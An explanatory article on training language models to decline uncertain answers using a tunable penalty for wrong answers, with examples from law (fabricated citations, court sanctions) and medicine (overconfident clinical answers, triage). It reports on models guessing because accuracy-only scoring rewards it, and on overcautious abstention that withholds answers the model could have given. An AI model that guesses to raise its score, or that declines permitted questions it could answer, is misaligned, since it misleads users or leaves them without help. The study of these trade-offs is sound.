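# Training language models to abstain under a tunable penalty for wrong answers, in medicine and law

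## What the parameter changes in a model's behaviour

A language model will usually answer a question whether or not it has good grounds for its answer. Developers can train it to decline when its answer would probably be wrong, using a single number to set how much worse a wrong answer scores than no answer. Raising this number makes the model decline to answer, or qualify its answer, more often when it is uncertain, so it makes fewer errors but leaves more questions open. Such control is desirable in medicine and law because a confident mistake can injure a patient or lose a client's case.

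Suppose a ward nurse asks a model whether a patient with poor kidney function needs a smaller dose of an antibiotic, and a trainee lawyer asks it which section of an employment statute defines "worker". The model is 70% sure of each answer, meaning it is right about seven times in ten on questions like these. The trainee will open the statute anyway, so a wrong section number wastes only a minute while a right one saves several, and the model should answer. The nurse may act on the reply and could ask a pharmacist instead. Three wrong answers in ten is too many there, so the model should decline, even though it is equally confident. If the trainee had asked for a filing deadline and meant to rely on the reply, 70% would be too low for that question as well.

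If a correct answer scores 1 point, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points, where λ is the wrong-answer penalty, then ten answers at 70% confidence score 7 − 3λ points on average. That is 4 points when λ = 1, so answering is better, and −8 when λ = 5, so declining is better. The break-even point is λ = 7/3, or about 2.3. In general, answering has the higher expected score when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1+λ), the confidence threshold.

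### Why ordinary training favours a guess

A model first learns by predicting the next word across a huge body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) showed that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Developers then refine the model by imitation, reward, or both.

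Supervised fine-tuning trains a model by imitation. The developer collects questions with a target reply for each and adjusts the model to make those replies more probable. In the notation of *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), training minimises the sum of −log p(target | question) over the examples. To teach a model to abstain this way, a developer can first test it, then use "I don't know" as the target for each question it fails. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure as typical of the early methods. However, the basic formula has no separate penalty for wrong answers. When the target is the correct dose, giving probability to a wrong dose increases this sum by as much as giving the same probability to "I don't know".

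Reward training, or reinforcement learning, needs no target replies when a program can check the answers. The model writes several replies to a question, and the program scores each one against an answer key. Training then makes replies that score above average more likely and the others less likely. Usually a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0. Suppose that of eight replies to the nurse's question, two are right, four give the wrong dose and two are "I don't know". The average score is 0.25, so training favours the two right replies and discourages the wrong doses and the "I don't know" replies equally.

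If each wrong answer scores −1 instead, the average falls to −0.25. "I don't know" scores 0, which is above that average, so the training step makes declining more likely. If four of the six attempts had been right, the average would have been +0.25, and the step would have made declining less likely under the same penalty. This three-way reward assigns separate values to correct answers, abstentions and errors. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained models with several values of λ and found that higher values generally led to fewer wrong answers and more declined questions.

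The argument that right-or-nothing scoring rewards guessing comes from Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper. Under such scoring, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and declining scores 0. Some answer to the question is correct, so if the list of possible answers is finite, at least one of them must have a probability above zero. Giving that answer has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example of guessing a birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, and over thousands of questions a model that guesses ends up with a higher score than one that declines.

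A reward encourages guessing when it scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, whether that score is 0 or −1. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard reward as +1 for correct and −1 for incorrect, and reaches the same conclusion because "I don't know" then counts as incorrect too.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing when unsure mainly because of the benchmarks developers use to compare them. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, where "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer containing fabrications.

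*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, tests whether grading by accuracy alone discourages improvement. It added a safeguard to four leading models: each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined if they did not. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the safeguard lowered the share of right answers from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for xAI's Grok 4. When each error lost one point, however, it raised Gemini's average score from 0.43 to 0.52 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.21. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 moved in the same directions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard. It is harder to establish whether developers have rejected such safeguards for that reason,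 and OpenAI grants that evaluations do not cause fabrication directly, but only by influencing what people choose to build and release.

Researchers share no standard loss or name for it, and their symbols vary. Mohamadi and colleagues write λ for the penalty, while Kalai and colleagues write L in their 2026 paper. Their 2025 paper starts from a confidence target t and sets the penalty at t/(1−t). Wu and colleagues use the same expression but call t a risk threshold. Other researchers fix the penalty for errors at 1 and vary the reward for declining. The term "conservativeness parameter" can cover all of these, meaning any number in a training loss or reward that sets how sure a model must be before answering scores better than declining.

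### One hundred questions

Abstention means declining to answer because the answer may be wrong. In a safety refusal, the model instead declines because it judges the request harmful, for example when a user asks for a lethal dose. The model can be quite sure of the answer in such cases, and a penalty for wrong answers is not aimed at safety refusals.

A model that hedges instead of abstaining still answers, but marks the doubtful parts, makes them less specific or leaves them out. Kalai and colleagues give the example of replying "Sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30". Sorting replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" makes it possible to count them, but they concede that this is "a false trichotomy", since it ignores hedged answers and treats all errors as equally bad.

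A hypothetical test has 100 medical and legal questions with known answers. It includes no harmful requests, and the models give no hedged replies. One model answers all 100 questions and gets 77 right. A copy trained to abstain declines 20 of them, of which it would have got 5 right and 15 wrong. A third model has learned less medicine and law than the other two and answers every question.

| | Always answers | Cautious copy | Less informed model |
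|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 77 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong | 23 | 8 | 28 |
| Declined | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy (right, out of all 100) | 77% | 72% | 72% |
| Coverage | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Selective risk | 23% | 10% | 28% |
| Conditional accuracy | 77% | 90% | 72% |
| Points with λ = 1 | 54 | 64 | 44 |
| Points with λ = 9 | −130 | 0 | −180 |

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong (8 out of 80 for the cautious copy), and conditional accuracy is the share that are right. The 5 questions that the copy declined but would have got right are false abstentions. The term also covers declined questions whose correct answer was available to the model, such as in a document the user supplied.

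The cautious copy and the less informed model both answer 72% of questions correctly, but the copy gives 8 wrong answers and the less informed model gives 28. By accuracy alone, the training that removed 15 errors looks like a loss of five points of knowledge. Subtracting a penalty of λ for each wrong answer separates the two models. Answering the 20 declined questions would have gained the copy 5 points and lost it 15λ, so declining them is the better policy whenever λ is above one third.

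In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined 2.6%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini seems to know more. They then added a line to each question saying that only correct answers earn credit and that the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini's was 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini was, if anything, slightly better informed. It attempted about 62 more questions in every hundred than before, and got roughly 6 of them right and 56 wrong, which suggests that it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

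Other single scores also mislead. Zhang and colleagues point out that accuracy counts a declined question as an error, while the share of all questions answered wrongly counts it as a success. Subtracting that share from accuracy scores a declined question halfway between a right and a wrong answer. They compare a model with the same rates as the cautious copy to one that answers only 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. The second model makes far fewer errors and has higher conditional accuracy, but it is useless for most questions, and the first might do just as well if it answered only the 5% it was surest of. A fair comparison needs to measure selective risk when both models answer the same share of questions.

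A drop in the number of errors also doesn't prove that a model has learned when to abstain. If the always-answering model declined 20 of the 100 questions at random, its wrong answers would drop from 23 to about 18, but its selective risk would still be 23%. The cautious copy's selective risk is 10% because it declines questions that it would usually get wrong. Wu and colleagues use the declined questions to test for excess caution. The share that the model could have answered correctly should be lower than the confidence threshold. For the cautious copy, that share is 5 out of 20, or 25%, which is acceptable at a threshold of 50% but too high at a threshold of 20%.

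To choose well between answering and abstaining, a model needs a usable estimate of its chance of being right. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. Similarly, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain on about 70% of those days. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions, stating 90% confidence on each, and declines the other 20, stating 25% confidence on each. If 72 of its answers are right and it would have been right on 5 of the questions it declined, it is calibrated, even though it gives 8 wrong answers.

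Calibration alone is therefore a poor measure of safety. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that is always wrong is perfectly calibrated if it always states 0% confidence. A model that is always right but always states 0% has the worst possible calibration, yet a user who ignores the stated confidence would be much better off with it.

### The reject option

The idea of weighing errors against non-answers is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered machines that read printed characters, which may be hard to make out because of deteriorating print or noise in the device. Such a machine can reject a character instead of naming it. Chow's optimum system minimises the expected risk, using weights fixed in advance for the consequences of each decision. An alternative version minimises the error rate for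 a given rejection rate. These are close to the two choices a developer has now, setting a penalty or setting a coverage. VisionBib's computer vision bibliography, in the section *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, lists the paper as the first to introduce rejection into classification.

In 1970 Chow derived an optimum rule for rejecting inputs and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the cost-based model to the 1970 paper, although Chow's 1957 paper already included the weights. Researchers working on selective classification kept the reject option and made coverage and risk the standard pair of measures. Zhang and colleagues take this framework from Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 work.

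In a classifier of this sort, the rejection rule can be separate from the part that recognises the character, so an engineer can change the rule without changing the rest. A language model trained to abstain uses the same network to produce "I don't know" and its answers, so a penalty applied during training can change the answers too.

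## What wrong answers and missing answers cost in medicine and law

The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on how much harm it does compared with giving no answer. Wrong answers are easier to study in law than in medicine, because judges publish decisions describing the mistakes they catch, while a patient who follows bad advice at home rarely leaves a record. Few studies in either field measure the harm caused by missing answers.

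### False citations and misread cases

A language model that drafts a court document will cite earlier decisions to support its arguments, whether or not those decisions exist. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the free default in ChatGPT, then looked up the more than 8,000 citations the models produced. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

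If each document has ten citations and errors occur independently, about half of documents would contain at least one false citation at a rate of 6.57%, compared with 12% of documents at the lower rate. Errors probably cluster, so the true shares would be smaller. However, Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name and reference belonged to different cases. They did not count real cases cited for something the court never decided, so their rates are a minimum.

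The reliability of models' citations also varies with the type of source. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that 66.9% of references to precedents were false in models' answers to the exam's writing task, compared with 14.8% of references to statutes.

Legal research tools try to prevent such errors with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model writes its answer from documents retrieved from a database. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to three commercial RAG tools. They marked a response as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or answered correctly without citing a source. The two right-hand columns below are calculated from their figures for accurate and incomplete responses.

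| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | False or wrongly sourced | False or wrongly sourced, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 34% | 45% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 19% | 50% |

Ask Practical Law AI often had no full answer because it drew on a smaller collection of documents. When it did answer, it was no more trustworthy. It combined low coverage with high selective risk, so its users went without many answers and gained no extra safety.

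Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral on a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money, but the Supreme Court had decided the opposite. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, since a lawyer has to read the decision to notice them.

The vendors have updated these products since 2024, but later tests still find many errors. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law to Westlaw and LexisNexis tools that compare laws across states. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and LexisNexis's 64%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the existing provisions, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. LexisNexis's tool found only 29% of the provisions. A lawyer who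 sees that a state is missing from a tool's list will probably conclude that the state has no such law, so the omission does not count as abstention.

The answer key also had gaps because the government lawyers who compiled it had missed some provisions, so some correct answers were counted as errors. When the team checked the apparent errors of a competing tool that some of the researchers had helped develop, its measured accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. The team did not check the commercial tools' errors in the same way, so those tools' scores may be somewhat too low.

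*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight retrieval systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, partly because long answers contain many claims. The best system's answers on data protection contained about 18 claims each. Only 1.5% of those claims lacked support, but 20% of the answers had at least one unsupported claim. Unsupported claims are not always false. For one system built on GPT-5, 36% of data protection answers contained unsupported claims, but only 5% contained claims that the evidence contradicted.

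Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 American legal research questions without knowing who or what had produced them. Three specialist legal products averaged 80% accuracy when they gave a response, and ChatGPT also scored 80%. Every participant struggled with the one question that asked for a survey of all 50 states, and having only one such question may explain some of the difference from Afane and colleagues' results. Vendors could also withdraw their products before publication, and at least one of them is a Vals AI customer.

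Newer models still have this problem. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) removed the correct court ruling from a list of options. Six language models available in October 2026 still picked a wrong ruling 38% to 86% of the time.

### What courts have done about it

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, along with a few in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the count as 712 in December 2025. When Demir consulted the database on 19 October 2026, it held 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker for Britain. His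 *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reported that the tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

This growth does not show that models are getting worse, because more people probably use them for court papers now and judges have learned what to look for. The count also cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contained AI errors that went unnoticed or how many people used AI without any error.

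Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in the database on 12 October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. Only 117 of the lawyers' entries name the AI tool used. ChatGPT is named most often, but 30 to 40 entries name products made for lawyers, so avoiding general chatbots is not enough.

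Many entries record only a warning. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyers' entries and a sum of money in 158, with a median of $3,000. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent case, two lawyers and their firm received a $5,000 penalty in 2023 for a filing that cited invented court decisions. The largest sum in an American case involving a lawyer is $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where someone deleted the fake cases from a filing but left the statements of law that rested on them, which the court called a cover-up. Candour can reduce the penalty. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

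Judges can also remove lawyers from a case. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California attorney from a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) describes a judge removing the lawyers on both sides.

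Wrong answers may harm other people too. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes an appeal that included police testimony invented by ChatGPT. In May 2026 Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case in which, according to Charlotin, both a prosecutor and a judge used AI. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on nonexistent authorities.

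New rules mostly require people to check AI output. Since September 2025, California has required its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address false output. Its State Bar has proposed, but not yet adopted, a duty for lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. In June 2026 the Texas Supreme Court gave preliminary approval to a rule under which anyone who signs a filing vouches that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar change to another state's rules. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring a certificate about AI use but decided against it. The state measures place the duty on courts and on the people who file documents, and leave developers free to decide how cautious a model should be.

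### Who can check an answer

A lawyer with access to a commercial database can discover that a case is invented by looking it up. If she always does this before relying on a citation, a false one wastes some of her time but does little other harm. Errors about what a real case says take longer to catch. Some lawyers have told judges that they didn't have time to check, so a developer cannot assume that professional users will catch a model's errors just because they can.

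People who represent themselves are less able than lawyers to catch invented cases. Liu and colleagues point out that they often don't know AI can invent cases and lack access to commercial databases, which may charge up to $100 per search. Canada has a free database of judgments from all its courts, and one Canadian court said that checking a case takes only "a simple search", but American courts cannot expect litigants to check cases that easily.

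Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and had AI agents look for them. An agent using GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of its flags were correct. Gaps in the free databases made false alarms more likely. A lookup in one free database failed to find 132 genuine citations. GPT-5 flagged 25% of these as false, and Google's weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. A litigant who relied on the weaker checker might discard genuine citations along with invented ones.

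Lay people may also ask questions that rest on a mistake about the law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that a model will probably accept the mistake and build its answer on it. The evidence is mixed. The commercial tools in Magesh and colleagues' test did best on questions with false premises, but the test had only 22 of these, and a tool could get credit for reporting that it had found no relevant source. Das and colleagues found high error rates on such questions, which they wrote by hand.

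### Overconfident answers in medicine

For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar clue points to the wrong answer. In one question, a patient takes an anticoagulant, which would normally raise suspicion of a brain bleed, but the patient is described as having no brain. In 53 of the questions, one option is to seek more information. Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best four models, from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, scored between 48% and 52%.

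To measure confidence, the researchers asked each model every question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and checked how often the answers agreed. Even the best models' answers agreed more often than they were right, which means the models were overconfident. This is a problem for the safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, in which a model declines to answer if two of its answers differ, because a model that repeats the same mistake passes the check.

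These results show that a model can be consistently wrong about medicine, but not how often this happens on a ward. Kim and colleagues designed the questions to mislead, and they tested models that developers have since replaced. They also cite a large study in which models did poorly at making recommendations for real emergency-room visits. That task is closer to triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care.

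Few researchers have observed models in actual care. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies published up to April 2026, of which 52 used benchmarks or existing records, 17 simulated clinical work, and 9 took place in real clinical settings. Only 9 of the 78 described any monitoring after deployment. A benchmark can show that a model gives bad advice, but to find out whether the advice hurt anyone, researchers have to follow patients, or at least ask clinicians what they did with it.

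### Doshi's risk score

A wrong date for a drug's approval will rarely hurt anyone, but a wrong dose might. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed scoring medical replies by the harm they could do if a patient acted on them. To compute the Risk-Sensitive Hallucination Score, a program searches the reply for phrases that:

- tell the patient to start, stop or change a treatment
- warn against a drug or an action
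- give a dose
- advise on how urgently to seek care
- name a high-risk drug such as insulin
- express unjustified certainty.

Each phrase has a weight, which Doshi set by hand. Telling someone not to seek medical care, for example, has a higher weight than a general remark about urgency. The score is then

(total weight of the phrases found) / (1 + log(1 + length of the reply))

where length is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes. With natural logarithms, the divisor is about 4.4 for a reply of 30 tokens and 6.7 for one of 300. A long reply therefore needs more risky language than a short one to get the same score, but not ten times as much.

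The score does not measure whether the advice is correct. One of Doshi's test questions comes from a patient who missed a dose of the blood thinner warfarin. Suppose mentioning a double dose has a weight of 3, warning against something has 2, and naming warfarin has 1. A 30-token reply that tells the patient to take a double dose of warfarin scores 4/4.4, or about 0.9. A reply of the same length that tells the patient *not* to scores 6/4.4, or about 1.4, so the safe advice is scored as riskier. Doshi also measures how closely the reply matches the question in meaning, which helps find risky advice that is off topic but does not measure correctness either.

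Doshi tried the score on 200 made-up patient questions, using three sizes of FLAN-T5, a family of small, older models. Instructions to start, stop or change a treatment appeared in 31% of the largest model's replies, compared with 2.5% of the middle-sized model's. No reply included a dose, so the experiment cannot show how well the score works for dosing errors. Scores rose substantially when the prompts invited advice on managing a condition, so comparisons between models need to use the same prompts.

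Doshi intends the score for comparing models, and it could also help clinicians decide which replies to review first. But it would make a poor training penalty by itself. For example, another test question describes several hours of chest tightness and shortness of breath and asks whether the patient can wait it out at home. "Go to the emergency room" adds to the risk score, while "I don't know" scores zero.

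### What a declined question costs

A patient with chest tightness who is told "I don't know" may stay home that night, just as they might after false reassurance. The basic three-way reward gives abstaining zero points whatever the user does next, but in practice the user's next step matters a great deal. A nurse can call the pharmacist, and a trainee lawyer can look up the statute. According to Demir, a needless abstention means one extra lookup for a lawyer. But someone without a doctor or lawyer may have nobody else to ask.

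Lay people are more exposed to wrong answers than professionals because they can't check them, but they also lose more when the model declines to answer. It is not obvious which effect is larger, so the common intuition that a model for the public should be more cautious than one for professionals may not hold. The balance probably varies by question. For example, a litigant can still describe the facts to the judge without a case citation, but may miss a filing deadline if the model doesn't provide it.

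People referred to a professional may also get a wrong answer. In Vals AI's study, lawyers working without generative AI scored 69% overall, and the AI products scored 74% to 78%. The lawyers may have lost marks for writing shorter answers, but the result gives little reason to think a lawyer's answer is always safer. In Kim and colleagues' study, the physicians did better than the models on average. But of the 20 questions that most physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 answered nine correctly in at least 11 of 15 attempts, and eight correctly in at most 4. If it had declined all 20, it would have avoided some confident errors but also withheld some correct answers that the physicians needed.

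There is little evidence on whether chatbots help people who have no lawyer. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) notes that giving users legal advice through a chatbot breaks the rules on unauthorised legal practice in most American states. Some scholars want to relax these rules to widen access to justice. Anecdotes describe some litigants who used AI to understand the law and won, and others who used it and fared badly, but the paper reports no empirical evidence on the quality of the advice. Liu and colleagues worry that sanctions will drive self-represented people away from AI altogether, but they did not measure this effect.

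Medical evidence on the harm from declining to answer is no better. Ferreira and Rosa list omitting critical information among the reported risks, alongside invented content. But the studies by Doshi and by Kim and colleagues scored replies and did not follow patients, so they cannot show how often a missing answer delays treatment.

A user whose question goes unanswered may also try a less careful tool. In the 100-question example, the always-answering model gave 23 wrong answers, while the cautious copy gave 8 and declined 20 questions. Suppose another tool would answer all 20 and get 16 wrong. If users took all the declined questions there, they would get 24 wrong answers in total, one more than the always-answering model gave. If they took half, they would get about 16. Under these assumptions, abstention reduces errors unless users take about 94% or more of the declined questions to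 the other tool. None of the studies above measured how many users switch, but a developer could find out by asking users or by looking at what they do after a refusal.

Demir knows of no empirical estimate of how many times worse a wrong citation is than a needless review, and expects the ratio to differ between a litigant drafting a first motion and a firm filing an appeal.

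## Choosing a value for the penalty

A developer who hasn't measured the costs can still work out the best decision for any set of costs they assume. A little algebra gives the answer and shows which costs are worth measuring.

### From three values to one threshold

Let c be the value of a correct answer, a the value of declining, and −w the value of a wrong answer. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving that answer is worth on average

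pc − (1 − p)w = p(c + w) − w

Declining is worth a. Answering is therefore better when p(c + w) − w > a, which rearranges to

p > (a + w)/(c + w)

With values of 1, 0 and −λ, the right-hand side becomes λ/(1+λ), the confidence threshold.

Adding the same number to all three values, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the threshold unchanged. A developer can therefore convert any scheme to the standard form using λ = (a + w)/(c − a), provided a correct answer is worth more than declining.

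Papers are easier to compare when their scoring rules are converted to a common penalty λ, the number of points lost for a wrong answer when a correct one earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. Kalai and colleagues (2025) use the formula λ = t/(1−t), where t is the confidence a model needs before it should answer. The formula gives a penalty of 3 for t = 0.75, but their paper lists it as 2, which requires only 66.7% confidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1−τ points for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where τ is the threshold. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, so λ is about 5.7.

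*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the reward at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varies the reward for abstaining, r_abs. The threshold t is then (1 + r_abs)/2, and the equivalent penalty is λ = (1 + r_abs)/(1 − r_abs). *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) measures how far each outcome falls short of a perfect score. The shortfall is 1 for abstaining and K = 1 + λ for an error. Dividing both by K gives Chow's version, in which the loss is 1 for an error and 1 − t for a rejection.

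| Penalty λ | Confidence threshold | Equivalent r_abs | Cost of an error (K) when abstaining costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.33 | 3 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 0.67 | 6 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 0.82 | 11 |
| 20 | 95.2% | 0.90 | 21 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.98 | 101 |

Jha and colleagues tried abstention rewards from −0.95 to 0.3. Mohamadi and colleagues calculate that this range corresponds to values of λ from 0.03 to 1.86, so even the most cautious setting requires only 65% confidence to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues tested values up to λ = 20.

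The threshold rises quickly at first and then flattens. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 2 adds almost 17 percentage points, while going from 20 to 100 adds fewer than 4. At the high end, the model has to distinguish 95% confidence from 99% confidence, which is hard to learn and test.

Low values may have no effect. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a well-calibrated model should never decline when λ is 1 or less. Jiang proves that in learning from examples with two possible labels, being allowed to abstain likewise brings no benefit until the threshold passes 50%. With four options, the most likely one has at least a 25% chance of being right, so the penalty has no effect until it passes one third.

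The threshold is also the minimum confidence for each answer, not the average. A model that answers only when it is at least 83.3% sure will be much surer of many of its answers, so its conditional accuracy should be above 83.3%. A law firm that wants 95% of a tool's answers to be right can probably use a penalty well below 19, the value that would require 95% confidence in every answer.

### A citation and an emergency

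Suppose that, by Demir's measure, a wrong citation causes k times as much loss as a needless review, meaning a review of a citation that was right. If the tool's citation has probability p of being right, the expected loss is k(1 − p) from using it and p from sending it to a lawyer. Using it has the lower expected loss when p > k/(1+k), so k serves as λ.

A firm could estimate k from its own work. Suppose, using invented figures, that a needless review takes six minutes of a lawyer's time, worth $30, and a wrong citation that reaches a court costs the firm $3,000 on average. If the lawyer catches 19 out of 20 wrong citations before filing, each wrong citation costs $150 on average, so k = 5 and the tool should offer a citation only when its confidence is at least 83.3%. If she files without checking, k = 100 and the threshold is 99%. The right penalty therefore depends on how carefully people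 check the output as well as on how much harm an error does.

The firm must also decide which reviews to count. A review that catches a bad citation takes six minutes, just as an unneeded one does. If every review counts as a loss of 1, whether or not it was needed, then using the citation has the lower expected loss when p > 1 − 1/k. At k = 5, the threshold falls from 83.3% to 80%. At k = 1, it falls from 50% to zero, so the tool should never ask for a review.

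In the medical version, the decision is whether to send a patient to hospital. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, uses the rule that a patient should go if the probability of a true emergency exceeds a break-even value, which depends only on how many times worse a missed emergency is than a needless trip. If it is 20 times worse, the break-even value is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A model should then recommend staying at home only if it assigns a probability of at least 95.2% to that being safe. A patient with an 8% chance of an emergency should go to hospital, even though 23 out of 25 such patients would not have one.

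### When declining does harm

In the triage example, the alternative to reassurance is a trip to hospital, and a model that only says "I don't know" has not recommended one. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of AI systems on medical consultations, included a hypothetical adviser who did nothing in every case. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI models. Most of the models' severe errors were also failures to include something the patient needed. A patient who hears "I don't know" can still ask someone else, so 37% overstates the harm of abstaining wherever other help is available, but a value of zero for abstaining is often too generous.

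Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one −5, and declining −2, because the patient lives far from a clinic and will have to guess. The confidence threshold for answering is then (−2 + 5)/(1 + 5), or 50%. If declining were worth 0, the threshold would be 83.3%. If the model is 70% sure of an answer, giving it is worth 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8 on average, which is better than the −2 for declining.

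Under the conversion formula, these three values lead to the same decisions as a penalty of 1. A developer who considers the harm of wrong answers but forgets the harm of declining to answer could therefore train with λ = 5 when λ = 1 was right. If declining is as bad as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the model should always answer.

Some scoring schemes charge for declining only when the model would have been right. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, give a general rule that covers this case. It compares two differences:

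- G, the gain from giving a right answer instead of withholding it
- H, the harm avoided by withholding a wrong answer instead of giving it

The model should answer when p > H/(G + H), and the equivalent penalty is λ = H/G. In the example, deducting 2 points only for needless abstentions makes G = 3 and H = 5, so the threshold is 62.5% and λ is about 1.7. A developer can train with that penalty without finding out what the model would have said when it abstained.

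Penalizing abstention only when the model would have answered correctly makes sense for a lawyer, who is glad if an abstention prompts a review that catches a bad citation, but less sense for a patient far from a clinic, because every abstention leaves that patient without advice, whether or not the model's answer would have been right.

### Errors of unequal severity

So far every wrong answer to a question has had the same cost. Suppose instead that harmless errors cost 1 and grave ones cost 50, and that a model is 90% sure of its answers to two questions about doses. On the first question, the remaining 10% splits into a 9% chance of a harmless error and a 1% chance of a grave one. Answering is worth

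0.90 − 0.09 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = +0.31

On the second question the split is 5% and 5%, and answering is worth

0.90 − 0.05 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.65

The average severity of an error is 5.9 on the first question and 25.5 on the second, which correspond to thresholds of 85.5% and 96.2%. The model has a 90% chance of being right on each, so it should answer the first and decline the second. A single penalty can't produce both decisions, because it sets the same threshold for both questions.

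One remedy is to give each question its own penalty L for a wrong answer, as *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does in a test of 15,000 questions. Declining a question that has an answer carries a penalty of 2, so a model should answer when p is at least (L − 2)/(1 + L), which is the general formula with a = −2.

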